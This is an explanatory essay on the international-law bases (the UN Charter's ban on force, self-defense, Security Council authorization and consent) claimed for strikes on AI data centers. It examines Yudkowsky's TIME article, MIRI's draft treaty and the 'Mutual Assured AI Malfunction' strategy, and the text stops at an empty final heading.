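# Legal bases claimed in proposals to strike noncompliant AI data centers

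## When international law allows one state to use force against another

International law forbids states to use force against one another, with a few exceptions. The main rules are in the 1945 UN Charter, and lawyers call this body of law the *jus ad bellum*, the law on resorting to force. It now bears on artificial intelligence because several proposals for preventing superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could end in an attack on a data center in another country. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes military action to destroy AI hardware among the measures open to its parties. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff in which states sabotage or attack a rival's AI project before it can give the rival a strategic monopoly. The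 target would be a noncompliant data center, meaning one that does AI work forbidden by a treaty or by the states threatening to strike, whether or not the host state accepted the rule.

Data centers are the proposed target because training a frontier model takes a large concentration of specialized chips, which is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which draws on satellite images, permits and company announcements, lists the biggest site at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. But one site can serve many users at once, so a strike might destroy much besides the training run that prompted it.

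### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ban covers a missile strike on a privately owned data center because the strike also hits a state's territory. On most views, it also covers cyber operations with comparable effects, though states disagree about where the threshold lies.

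According to RULAC's *Use of force*, part of an online guide to the law of armed conflict, the ban on force also exists in customary law. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that grow out of general state practice, and it binds every state, including those that stay out of treaties. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, found that the UN Charter's rules apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, relies on that opinion to conclude that the rules cover military uses of AI. In a data center strike, the AI is the target and the weapon may be an ordinary missile, but the Charter also has no separate rules for force used against dangerous technologies.

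The ban also rules out force as a penalty for violating a treaty. The states wronged by a violation may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to bring the violator back into compliance, such as suspending their own obligations toward it. Countermeasures may not involve force. A government that wants to bomb a treaty violator therefore needs another legal basis, and the Charter's text provides two.

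### Self-defense

Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. The victim may respond alone or with help from other states (collective self-defense), and needs no prior approval. The defending state must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and its right to act lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. On Roscini's reading, Council action suspends the right only if that action is effective in the circumstances, so a resolution deploring the situation would presumably not be enough.

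An armed attack triggers the right of self-defense. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ treated armed attacks as a narrower category than "force", limited to uses of force with serious scale and effects. Many states and writers accept anticipatory self-defense, which is force used against an imminent attack, but many others reject it. Preventive force, used against a danger that is not yet imminent, has far less support, and Roscini finds no basis for it in the Charter or in general state practice.

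Customary law adds two conditions that the Charter's text does not mention, necessity and proportionality. To establish necessity, a state must show that it had no reasonable alternative to armed force, such as negotiation, economic sanctions or police action. It need not have tried these if it could reasonably expect them to fail. Proportionality is more contested. Most scholars compare the response with what it takes to halt and repel the attack. A rival reading compares the response with the size of the attack itself. This reading has some support in the ICJ's 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, which found that the United States had responded disproportionately by destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after a mine damaged, but did not sink, one American warship. Roscini prefers the majority view because the rival one could leave a state without the only means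 that would stop an attack.

On Roscini's account, an armed attack is a separate requirement from these conditions, and a state must establish one before it can assess whether a response is necessary. This distinction matters a great deal in the AI case, because someone who argues that only a strike could stop a dangerous training run has made an argument about necessity but has not established an armed attack.

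### Security Council authorization

The Charter's other exception is for action by the Security Council under Chapter VII. The Council is a body of fifteen states with primary responsibility for international peace. Under Article 39 it determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications. If it considers that these "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", Article 42 allows it to act with air, sea or land forces. The words "would be" mean that the Council does not have to try sanctions first.

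The Charter's drafters expected members to make troops available to the Council under special agreements. No state has made one, and the Council instead authorizes willing states to use force, as it did for Somalia in 1992 and Haiti in 1994.

This exception is much wider in substance than self-defense, because it requires no armed attack and the Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". Article 2(7) generally keeps the UN out of domestic affairs but expressly exempts Chapter VII enforcement, so it would not bar such enforcement even if a host government argued that what its companies train is a domestic matter.

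A Security Council resolution authorizing force needs nine votes in favor, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member that hosted the data center could veto a strike on its own soil, because the Charter's requirement that parties to a dispute abstain applies only to certain votes on peaceful settlement. States also cannot bypass the Council by setting up their own regional organization, since Article 53 bars regional bodies from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorization.

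### Consent

Consent affects whether Article 2(4), which concerns force by one state against another, applies at all, so the Charter does not list it as an exception. Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023), in *Intervention by Invitation*, reason that an operation to which the territorial state has agreed infringes neither its sovereignty nor its political independence, so it counts as cooperation and needs no further justification. Butchard agrees that there is no intervention against the consenting state, but holds that there is still a use of force, at that state's request. The difference matters mainly when a state tries to give up its protection from force in advance, by treaty.

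A host government's consent makes force much easier to justify legally, as the campaign against the armed group ISIL shows. Legal writers are deeply divided over whether a state may invoke self-defense against an armed group on another state's territory, but Kritsiotis and colleagues report that they seem to agree that strikes on such a group raise no legal problem when the local government has consented. A state that intervenes against the host's will has to prove that its exception applies, whereas an operation at the government's invitation is presumed lawful unless a challenger proves otherwise. The main remaining dispute is over invitations to intervene in civil wars, where outside help may override a people's right to choose its own government. A strike on a data center would not normally raise that issue.

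The consent must be valid. A government must give it freely and actually express it; other states may not presume that it would have agreed if asked. Fraud or coercion can invalidate it. It covers only what its terms allow, so permission for commercial overflights does not cover military transports. It removes the wrongfulness of an act only toward the state that gave it, so bombers that cross a third country on the way need that country's permission too.

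A government that objects to a data center on its own territory would ordinarily send inspectors or cut off the power, and would not need another state to bomb the site. Consent is therefore likely to matter mainly when a government agreed to enforcement by joining a treaty but objects when other states move to enforce the treaty on its territory.

### Lawful, wise, and lawfully conducted

Whether a strike is lawful is a separate question from whether it is worth carrying out. A strike that satisfies all of these rules might still start a war between nuclear powers, or delay a project by a year and lead to a successor built in secret. An unlawful strike could be worth carrying out if ASI would be catastrophic, as some people expect.

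Whether an attack is lawful has practical consequences for the attacking state and for states that help it. A state that knowingly lends its airfields for an unlawful attack may itself be responsible. When American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Libya in 1986, Libya held Britain partly responsible, and the British government answered that the raid was lawful self-defense.

Once fighting begins, a different body of law, called *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs how states fight. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives a practical reason for this in *jus ad bellum and jus in bello*: it is often hard to determine who violated the Charter, each side would claim to be the victim of aggression, and the people caught up in the war need protection whichever side they belong to.

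UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, counts Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf on March 1, 2026 as the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centers. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* expressly sets aside whether Iran had any right to attack the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and considers only whether the strikes complied with the law on conducting hostilities. That law allows attacks on military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to that advantage. Public reports did not show whether any armed force was using the sites. If none was using them, and none was almost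 certain to do so, the strikes unlawfully targeted civilian objects, even if Iran was acting in self-defense. A strike on a facility training a model for civilian customers could be unlawful for the same reason.

The two bodies of law do overlap at one point. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ treated the nature of the target as one aspect of necessity and proportionality, and required the United States to show that the Iranian platforms it had attacked were legitimate military targets. A state that claimed self-defense for bombing a commercial data center would probably have to show the same about the data center.

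### The case of States A and B

Suppose a private company in State B is four months from finishing the training of a very large AI model. State A believes the result could be catastrophic and is considering an airstrike on the data center. State B may or may not have joined a treaty on AI, and it may or may not hold a permanent seat on the Security Council.

If State A relies on consent, it must show that someone with authority to consent for State B freely agreed to this kind of operation against this kind of facility. The strike must also stay within the terms of that agreement. State A would not need to prove that the model is dangerous unless the agreement makes that a condition.

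To get the Security Council to authorize force, State A has to persuade at least eight other members (nine if it has no seat) that the training run is a threat to the peace and that measures short of force would not deal with it. No permanent member may vote against the resolution. The four months are a diplomatic constraint more than a legal one, since the Charter imposes no waiting period. If the resolution passes, State A has to stay within the resolution's wording.

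State A can act in self-defense without anyone's agreement, but this basis requires the most proof. State A must identify an armed attack that has occurred or, if anticipatory self-defense is lawful at all, one that is imminent. It must explain how a company's training run amounts to such an attack or is about to produce one. It must also show that nothing short of force, including pressure on B's government to halt the run, would protect it in the time remaining, and that the strike goes no further than removing the danger.

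State A's sincere belief in the danger would not be enough under any of the three. The law is less settled on how to treat a state that uses force because of an honest mistake. In 1988, the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. The United States later suggested that a mistake of fact might not make a state responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. But that crew had minutes to decide about an aircraft already in the air, while State A would be acting on a forecast about a model that does not yet exist and would have four months to check that forecast.

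## The 2023 call for airstrikes and the treaty later drafted to permit them

The best-known call for a strike like the one State A is considering appeared in TIME on March 29, 2023. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had not signed it because he thought it asked for too little. In his view, if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

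Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models), cap the computing power allowed for any training run, gradually lower that cap, and track every GPU sold. They would also make "immediate multinational agreements" to keep the banned work from moving elsewhere. If governments receive intelligence that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", they should fear a shooting conflict less than a violation of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should make explicit in their diplomacy that nuclear-armed allies will run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

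These terms are incomplete because they cover countries outside the agreement but not members that cheat. They are also broad because they allow a strike over the construction of a cluster, well before any dangerous training run, based on whatever intelligence services report. Yudkowsky named no body to check those reports. He also did not mention the UN Charter, self-defense or the Security Council, so the article contains no legal argument for the strike.

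### Countries that never agreed

Critics soon objected that this was not treaty enforcement. Members of a treaty can agree on penalties for one another, but a country that never joined has not broken it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-signatory unless that country attacks a signatory first, as under a collective defense pact such as NATO. Those pacts rely on the right of self-defense, so they permit no force beyond what the UN Charter already allows.

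Some defenders of the article compared it to the ban on biological weapons. They argued that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly built such weapons would probably face retaliation from the convention's members, perhaps including military force. Even if this prediction is right, it does not show that the members would be entitled to attack. The prediction also looks doubtful, because India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and acquired nuclear weapons, and the treaty's members did not go to war to stop them.

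Yudkowsky largely accepted the objection. In notes posted on March 30 and 31, 2023, he agreed that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory for dangerous behavior would be "extraordinary". But he said there were precedents, including Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He also argued that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would be hopeless, so the allies had to be ready to act even if, say, Russia refused to join.

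The forum commenter thought Israel was right to bomb Osirak but denied that the raid was a precedent, because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorized it. The Security Council did condemn the raid. Osirak is an example of a government bombing a foreign facility out of fear of what it would later produce. It is weaker support for Yudkowsky's proposal, since Israel acted alone and did not claim to be enforcing a rule on behalf of an alliance.

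The notes also narrowed the original passage's target from any GPU cluster to a data center that "might kill everyone on Earth". Yudkowsky said he had always meant the policy to apply to nuclear powers too, even if they threatened nuclear retaliation. He denied having proposed nuclear strikes and supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

He gave a practical reason for announcing all this in advance. Both world wars, he said, had started partly because governments were unclear about what would make them fight. If Britain, the United States and China were going to destroy a large Russian GPU cluster whatever Russia threatened, Russia needed to know that before it built one. He added that the allies should be explicit even if they were wrong about the danger. This argument concerns avoiding miscalculation and applies equally to a strike with no legal basis. The announcement would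 also need its own legal basis, because Article 2(4) bans both the threat and the use of force.

### What Yudkowsky means by "lawful"

Yudkowsky answered people who accused him of calling for violence by distinguishing lawful force from unlawful force, though he did not claim that this distinction always matches the one between right and wrong. He developed the point in a 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In much of the essay he argues against private violence, partly because others would continue the same work if an attack removed one executive, researcher or company. He concludes that only a ban that holds everywhere could prevent ASI.

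The essay defines the distinction by whether the people subject to force can predict and avoid it. In a well-functioning state, official violence comes from a few sources and follows rules that ordinary people can learn, so anyone can avoid it by complying, as taxpayers do. The rules may still be unjust. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to data centers and describes the airstrike in his TIME article as a "state-sanctioned use of force to preserve a previously successful ban from disruption".

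His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, diplomats should tell it that the United States and China are terrified, and that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless North Korea shuts it down. Because the warning makes the strike predictable and North Korea can avoid it by complying, the strike is lawful force by the essay's standard.

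Under international law, a government's order cannot make an airstrike lawful, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter binds states. A clear ultimatum cannot either, since an aggressor can issue one too. The comparison with taxes also has an important flaw, because a legislature has authority over everyone in its country, whereas the United States and China have no such authority over North Korea. The Security Council comes closest to having it, but the essay does not make the strike depend on the Council's approval. The essay therefore uses "lawful" to mean state-sanctioned and predictable. This separates governments from vigilantes but leaves open whether the governments would be breaking the Charter.

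A reader commenting on the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but found no adequate argument for equating it with what states do. He cited the English Civil War as a counterexample, in which Parliament's use of force against Charles I drew its legitimacy from norms that the king was violating.

Yudkowsky's proposal can be read more generously, because he wants the force to back a treaty. If the target state had accepted written limits and consequences, a strike would look more like ordinary law enforcement. The essay refers to a draft treaty from his own organization, which does contain a legal argument.

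### The draft and its trigger

MIRI's draft has two versions. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters wrote that they were "not well-versed in international law" and offered the text as an illustration for governments and experts to rework. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI published a shorter account, the *Summary*, in May 2026. The article on force is almost the same in both versions, but the November revision replaced the body that supervises it.

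The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. This limit is low, since by the November paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Chip clusters with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored facilities.

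Article II also presumes that unauthorized AI development exceeding the training limits is meant to create superintelligence. Such development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If State B's company is over the limit, State A does not have to show that the company is trying to build ASI or is close to succeeding. The presumption does not cover every violation, so if State A found only a hidden chip cluster, it would still need evidence of the cluster's purpose. The presumption also applies only "for the purposes of this Agreement", so it would not help State A prove an armed attack under the Charter.

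### What Article XII permits

Article XII covers Protective Actions, the draft's name for measures that range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. To justify them, the parties recognize in the first paragraph that developing ASI anywhere would threaten all of them. They recall that states have a right to self-defense "[u]nder Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and as longstanding precedent", and add that the threat's scale and speed may require "pre-emptive actions". The paragraph leaves out Article 51's condition that an armed attack occurs.

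Paragraph 2 permits a party to act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at ASI, in violation of the treaty's main prohibitions. The word "imminently" recalls the law of anticipatory self-defense, which requires an imminent armed attack. The draft requires only that the forbidden AI work be under way or imminent. It therefore permits what lawyers usually call preventive force, since that work might be years away from producing anything able to harm another state.

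Paragraph 2 applies to any actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party". Like the TIME article, it treats outsiders as capable of violating rules they never accepted. Article I goes further and reserves to parties the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI if unsupervised. The drafters argue that a single success by anyone would be enough for catastrophe, and in a footnote they compare one ASI built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange. This danger explains why they want to reach non-parties, but it does not give the treaty legal force against them, and it is doubtful that the treaty has any.

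Each party decides for itself whether to strike. Article XI sets up a slower process, in which a suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, may then find a violation and recommend Protective Actions. But Article XII does not require any of these steps before a strike. In their commentary, the drafters hope the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

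This arrangement fits poorly with Yudkowsky's idea of lawful force. In his essay, he values force that comes from a short list of sources, while Article XII would let every party judge the evidence and attack. The numerical limits make the rule fairly easy to learn, but in an urgent case the treaty's Director-General could change the training limits immediately, for up to thirty days without further approval.

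### Last resort and the Security Council

Paragraph 2 requires Protective Actions to be "necessary and proportionate", terms used in the law of self-defense, and describes them as a last resort. Other approaches come first "[o]utside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The draft lists four: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council for action.

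An appeal to the Council is one option in the draft's open-ended list of examples. The draft does not require a party to wait for the Council's answer. If a resolution authorizing a strike were vetoed, the party could still attack without violating Article XII, but it would need another legal basis under the Charter.

The emergency exception may also be very wide. State A could not easily claim that it had no time, because its four months are enough for a Council meeting and at least some sanctions. But paragraph 1 describes ASI threats in general as fast, so a party could argue that every case is time-sensitive, and the draft sets no test for deciding which cases are.

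The next three paragraphs cover how a party carries out the action. Paragraph 3 lists cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the physical disabling of facilities. Under paragraph 4, parties are to minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". International humanitarian law is stricter because mission requirements do not override its limit on civilian harm. Paragraph 5 prohibits permanent occupation and the use of an action as a pretext for conquest, regime change or seizing resources.

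These limits would make a strike narrower than many past uses of force. They would help a state argue that its response was proportionate, but they could not satisfy Article 51's requirement of an armed attack.

### Reports and endings

A party that takes a Protective Action must publish a statement when the action starts or "as soon as security permits". In it, the party must explain the protective purpose, identify the targets, set the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met. The draft does not require the party to give a legal basis or to send the statement to the Security Council.

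Article 51 requires an immediate report to the Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), discussing the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, says the state using force must justify it to the Council under one of the Charter's exceptions. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ treated a missing report as possible evidence that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defense. One sentence directing parties to send their statements to the Council would fix the gap in the draft. Even without that sentence, UN members would still have to report under the Charter, and nothing in the draft stops them from doing so.

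A more serious gap is that the draft's rules for ending a Protective Action omit Security Council action, which can end the right of self-defense that the draft invokes. Under these rules, an action ends when the treaty's coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when someone verifies that the hardware has been surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting party decides that the threat has abated. If the Council ordered State B to admit inspectors and shut down the site, and State B complied, State A's right of self-defense under the Charter could lapse before any of these conditions were met.

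### The promise not to retaliate

In paragraph 8 the parties promise not to regard "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that actions meeting the article's requirements are not "an act of aggression or justification for the use of force". A party would therefore give up its claim to defend itself by force if another party bombed its data center. This goes much further than allowing inspectors in or accepting sanctions.

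The promise protects the attacker only from other parties, so a non-party could still treat the strike as an armed attack and respond in self-defense, with help from its allies. The promise also covers only actions that meet the requirements of Article XII. A government that had just lost a data center would probably deny that the evidence was credible or that the strike was a last resort, and the two sides would need someone to settle the dispute.

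Paragraph 9 gives that job to the Executive Council, which reviews every Protective Action afterward. In the September version, the Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. It decides these reviews, like most matters, by simple majority, and no member has a veto. It reports the results to a conference of all the parties.

The November version reduces the Council to the United States and China, though members may be added later, and drops the report to the conference. All "proactive" decisions require consensus. The text does not define "proactive" and contains no other voting rule for the Council's own findings, so either country could apparently block a finding that its own strike was disproportionate. The text also does not provide for a member to step aside when the Council reviews that member's conduct. The drafters justify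 the smaller Council on political grounds, since the two countries lead the field and no agreement would be viable without both. But these are also the two parties most likely to carry out a strike.

The Council's consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory. A case against either would then rest largely on the other's intelligence, much as the TIME article relied on intelligence to identify violations.

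Even if the Council condemned a strike, the listed remedies would fit the situation badly. They are the same ones it can apply to any violation: more monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, sanctions, and a recommendation of Protective Actions. They do not include compensation for a state that was wrongly attacked.

Smaller parties would have another reason to hesitate before ratifying the November text. In the September version, every party must accept an amendment to the main articles, although silence for 90 days can count as acceptance. In the November version, amendments take effect when the Executive Council agrees on them, so the United States and China could widen the permission to use force without the consent of countries that had already joined.

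### Authorizing a right or acknowledging one

Article XII combines two legal bases. Its first paragraph invokes self-defense, a right that states have with or without the treaty. Its second paragraph "authorizes" Protective Actions, which suggests that the permission comes from the treaty. MIRI's summary has the same ambiguity. It describes the agreement as acknowledging the right of states to carry out narrow cyber and military operations, but elsewhere describes Article XII as authorizing signatories to act.

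Treaty consent and self-defense could justify strikes on different targets. The parties' consent to the treaty can at most cover strikes on states that joined. Self-defense could cover strikes on any state, but the attacker would have to meet the conditions of Article 51, which an agreement among other states cannot waive. The authorization in paragraph 2 therefore adds little for a data center in a non-party, where the attacker would depend on self-defense alone unless the Security Council had acted. The draft applies the same standard, credible evidence of AI work, to both cases.

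The precedents in the November commentary do not settle the matter. The commentary starts from the view that states protect themselves regardless of precedent, and cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as one case in which international law has codified this idea. Chapter VII contains the right of self-defense in Article 51, but the commentary describes the Security Council's power to take military and other measures, a power that individual states do not have. If Chapter VII is the model, the Council should decide on the strike, but the draft treaty does not require this.

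Of the commentary's other examples, the Security Council imposed only the sanctions on Iran's nuclear program. Individual states were behind the rest: Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and that the United States and Israel reportedly built; the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025; and Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq. The drafters write that precedent shows a mechanism is feasible but does not guarantee that it will work. Precedent of this kind also does not show that a mechanism is lawful, since states have often used force that others considered illegal.

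The commentary on Article XI suggests escalation to the UN as an alternative. The drafters modeled the article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the gravest violations go to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. They note in the commentary that recommendations by the treaty's Executive Council "may be similarly escalated", but the treaty text contains no such step.

### Leaving the treaty

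Article XV lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same formula but requires 90 days' notice. During the twelve months, the withdrawing party must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, under the coalition's supervision. The drafters acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they found in earlier treaties.

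Under Article XV(4), a state that has left the treaty "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence indicates that it is working toward ASI. This may have little practical effect on a state that has handed over its hardware, but it matters more for one that leaves because it wants to build ASI and keeps its chips. A strike on that state's data center would rest on consent that it gave earlier and has since withdrawn.

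The drafters cite as precedent Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had already left the NPT. The resolution does show that leaving a treaty gives a state no immunity. But the Security Council adopted the resolution, and North Korea was subject to it as a UN member. North Korea's former NPT partners did not claim a right under that treaty to punish it, and the resolution did not authorize force.

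The commentary also mentions ways to make withdrawal harder without using force. American and Chinese officials could install mutual kill switches in each other's chip clusters. Chips could require regular license renewals from several countries, so that a departing state's hardware would stop working if the others refused. Countries could also place key AI infrastructure in third states, where others could confiscate it. The drafters left these measures out because they wanted to keep deterrence methods to a minimum. But a working kill switch would let State A stop the training run without an airstrike, so parties that had declined to install one would have a weaker legal argument that force was their only option.

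### Why the drafters wrote force into the text

The November commentary acknowledges that an agreement could leave the use of force implicit, as similar agreements often do. The drafters included it because they regard deterrence as central to the scheme and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences. Deterrence has to work even on a government that sincerely believes ASI would be beneficial and would not be persuaded to stop by warnings that the project is dangerous. Writing the rules down also let the drafters restrict the use of force, through the ban on conquest and the requirements for a public statement and a later review.

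Yudkowsky gives similar reasons in his 2026 essay. He wanted readers to know that this treaty, unlike some others, would have to be enforced. He also expected that if he left enforcement out, critics would call him naive for overlooking that it might be needed. He again warns of misunderstanding, citing Hitler, who on one historical view read Britain's polite warnings about Poland as conciliatory, and Saddam Hussein, who may have misjudged the response to his invasion of Kuwait. MIRI adds that governments that come to fear ASI may attack even without an agreement, and that the agreement would make this less likely by giving them inspections, dispute procedures and an orderly way to leave.

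These arguments for clarity are reasonable, and clarity also has some legal value, since a government that ratified Article XII could hardly claim it had never agreed to the possibility of a strike. But the clause raises a legal question that most arms control treaties avoid by not mentioning force. Under those treaties, a state that bombs a violator has to justify the strike under the Charter alone. Article XII expressly permits force more widely than the Charter does, so a government asked to ratify it would have to decide whether it can lawfully agree to that.

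## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: sabotage justified by survival

MIRI's drafters wanted governments to write the use of force into a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, describes a standoff in which governments would attack one another's AI projects without such a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

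### Why a rival's project threatens survival

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from a common premise in international relations, that states live in "an international system with no central authority" and must look after their own security. Superintelligence would speed up all military research, so a state that had it alone could develop weapons its rivals could not match. The paper distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but they would keep a working nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome that deterrent too, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

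All this assumes that the state keeps control of its AI. If it loses control, *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the AI to endanger every country, including the one that built it. Other governments therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control, and promises of good behavior would do little to reassure them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that frightened rivals would disable a state's AI project before it was finished. It cites two cases from the nuclear era. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, so the cases show that fear can make people consider a preventive attack but are weak evidence that governments would carry one out.

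The last step is deterrence. A government that expects rivals to disable its project has less reason to try for a monopoly. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that deterrence can keep the peace "without lengthy treaty negotiations" as long as governments recognize their situation.

The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the target chances to back down. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centers. At the top are broader hostilities, which could threaten assets unrelated to AI. State A's airstrike would be near the top. The authors call attacks on AI projects "maiming attacks" and think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

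### A strategy without a legal argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not mention the UN Charter, self-defense or international law. Its section on legal frameworks is about rules for AI agents. The omission fits the paper's premise of a world with no central authority, in which fear and capability alone can explain what states do. But the Charter gives the Security Council authority over threats to the peace, and the paper does not discuss asking the Council to act.

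The omission matters more because the paper gives advice as well as a prediction. It recommends that governments make their escalation ladders clear, build AI data centers far from cities and allow some inspection of them. It also says that the threat of maiming gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so that the state need not rely on espionage alone to decide "whether maiming is justified", but it gives no legal standard for "justified". The abstract describes the expected response as "preventive sabotage", and preventive force has very little legal support.

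In a question-and-answer section, the paper denies advocating attacks. This is consistent with the rest of the paper, since deterrence is meant to avoid having to attack. But the threat works only if the government making it is prepared to carry it out, so it would still need to know whether an attack would be lawful.

*Superintelligence Strategy* justifies sabotage on grounds of survival. The ICJ came close to giving survival independent legal weight in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense that put a state's survival at stake. On the most natural reading, though, the Court was considering what a state may do once it has a right of self-defense, and did not find that a threat to survival creates that right.

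### Self-defense or coercion

Legal language first appeared in the debate six months later, in a reply to critics. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had objected that threatening to sabotage a rival's project is "unilateral and coercive". They also doubted that the threat would work, because a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged.

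Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that the first objection "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to preserve some balance of power. They write that pursuing dominance through ASI "can be considered an act of war".

The two descriptions are compatible, since a country that repels an invasion acts coercively, and perhaps alone, but still in self-defense. So the RAND description does not show that a maiming threat is unlawful. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer does not show that it is lawful either, because that depends on whether a race for ASI can amount to an armed attack, which they do not try to establish. Calling the race an "act of war" does not settle that question. Article 51 does not use the phrase, and politicians often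 apply it to things like hacking and election interference that may fall well short of an armed attack.

At one point, Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that the *threat* of sabotage can be proportionate, not that sabotage itself can be. Elsewhere they go further, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI without human help. They also write that other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps" if a rival kept fortifying its project and refused to negotiate despite milder attacks.

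These passages set out conditions for attacking that the original paper left vague. But the conditions concern the rival's research methods and its refusal to cooperate, neither of which is an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also seem to measure proportionality against what is at stake, whereas lawyers usually measure it against what it takes to stop an attack. Their standard would permit almost anything if the stake is complete domination by a rival.

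They also expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to ASI as an "imminent threat to their continued existence". But maiming would have to happen earlier, while the rival is still trying to build ASI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that there would be time, because most projections put the gap between fully automated AI research and ASI at months to years. This supports their strategic case but weakens the legal one, because the more time State A has to organize an attack, the harder it is for State A to claim that the danger is imminent or that it had no time to try anything else.

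### Prediction and policy advice

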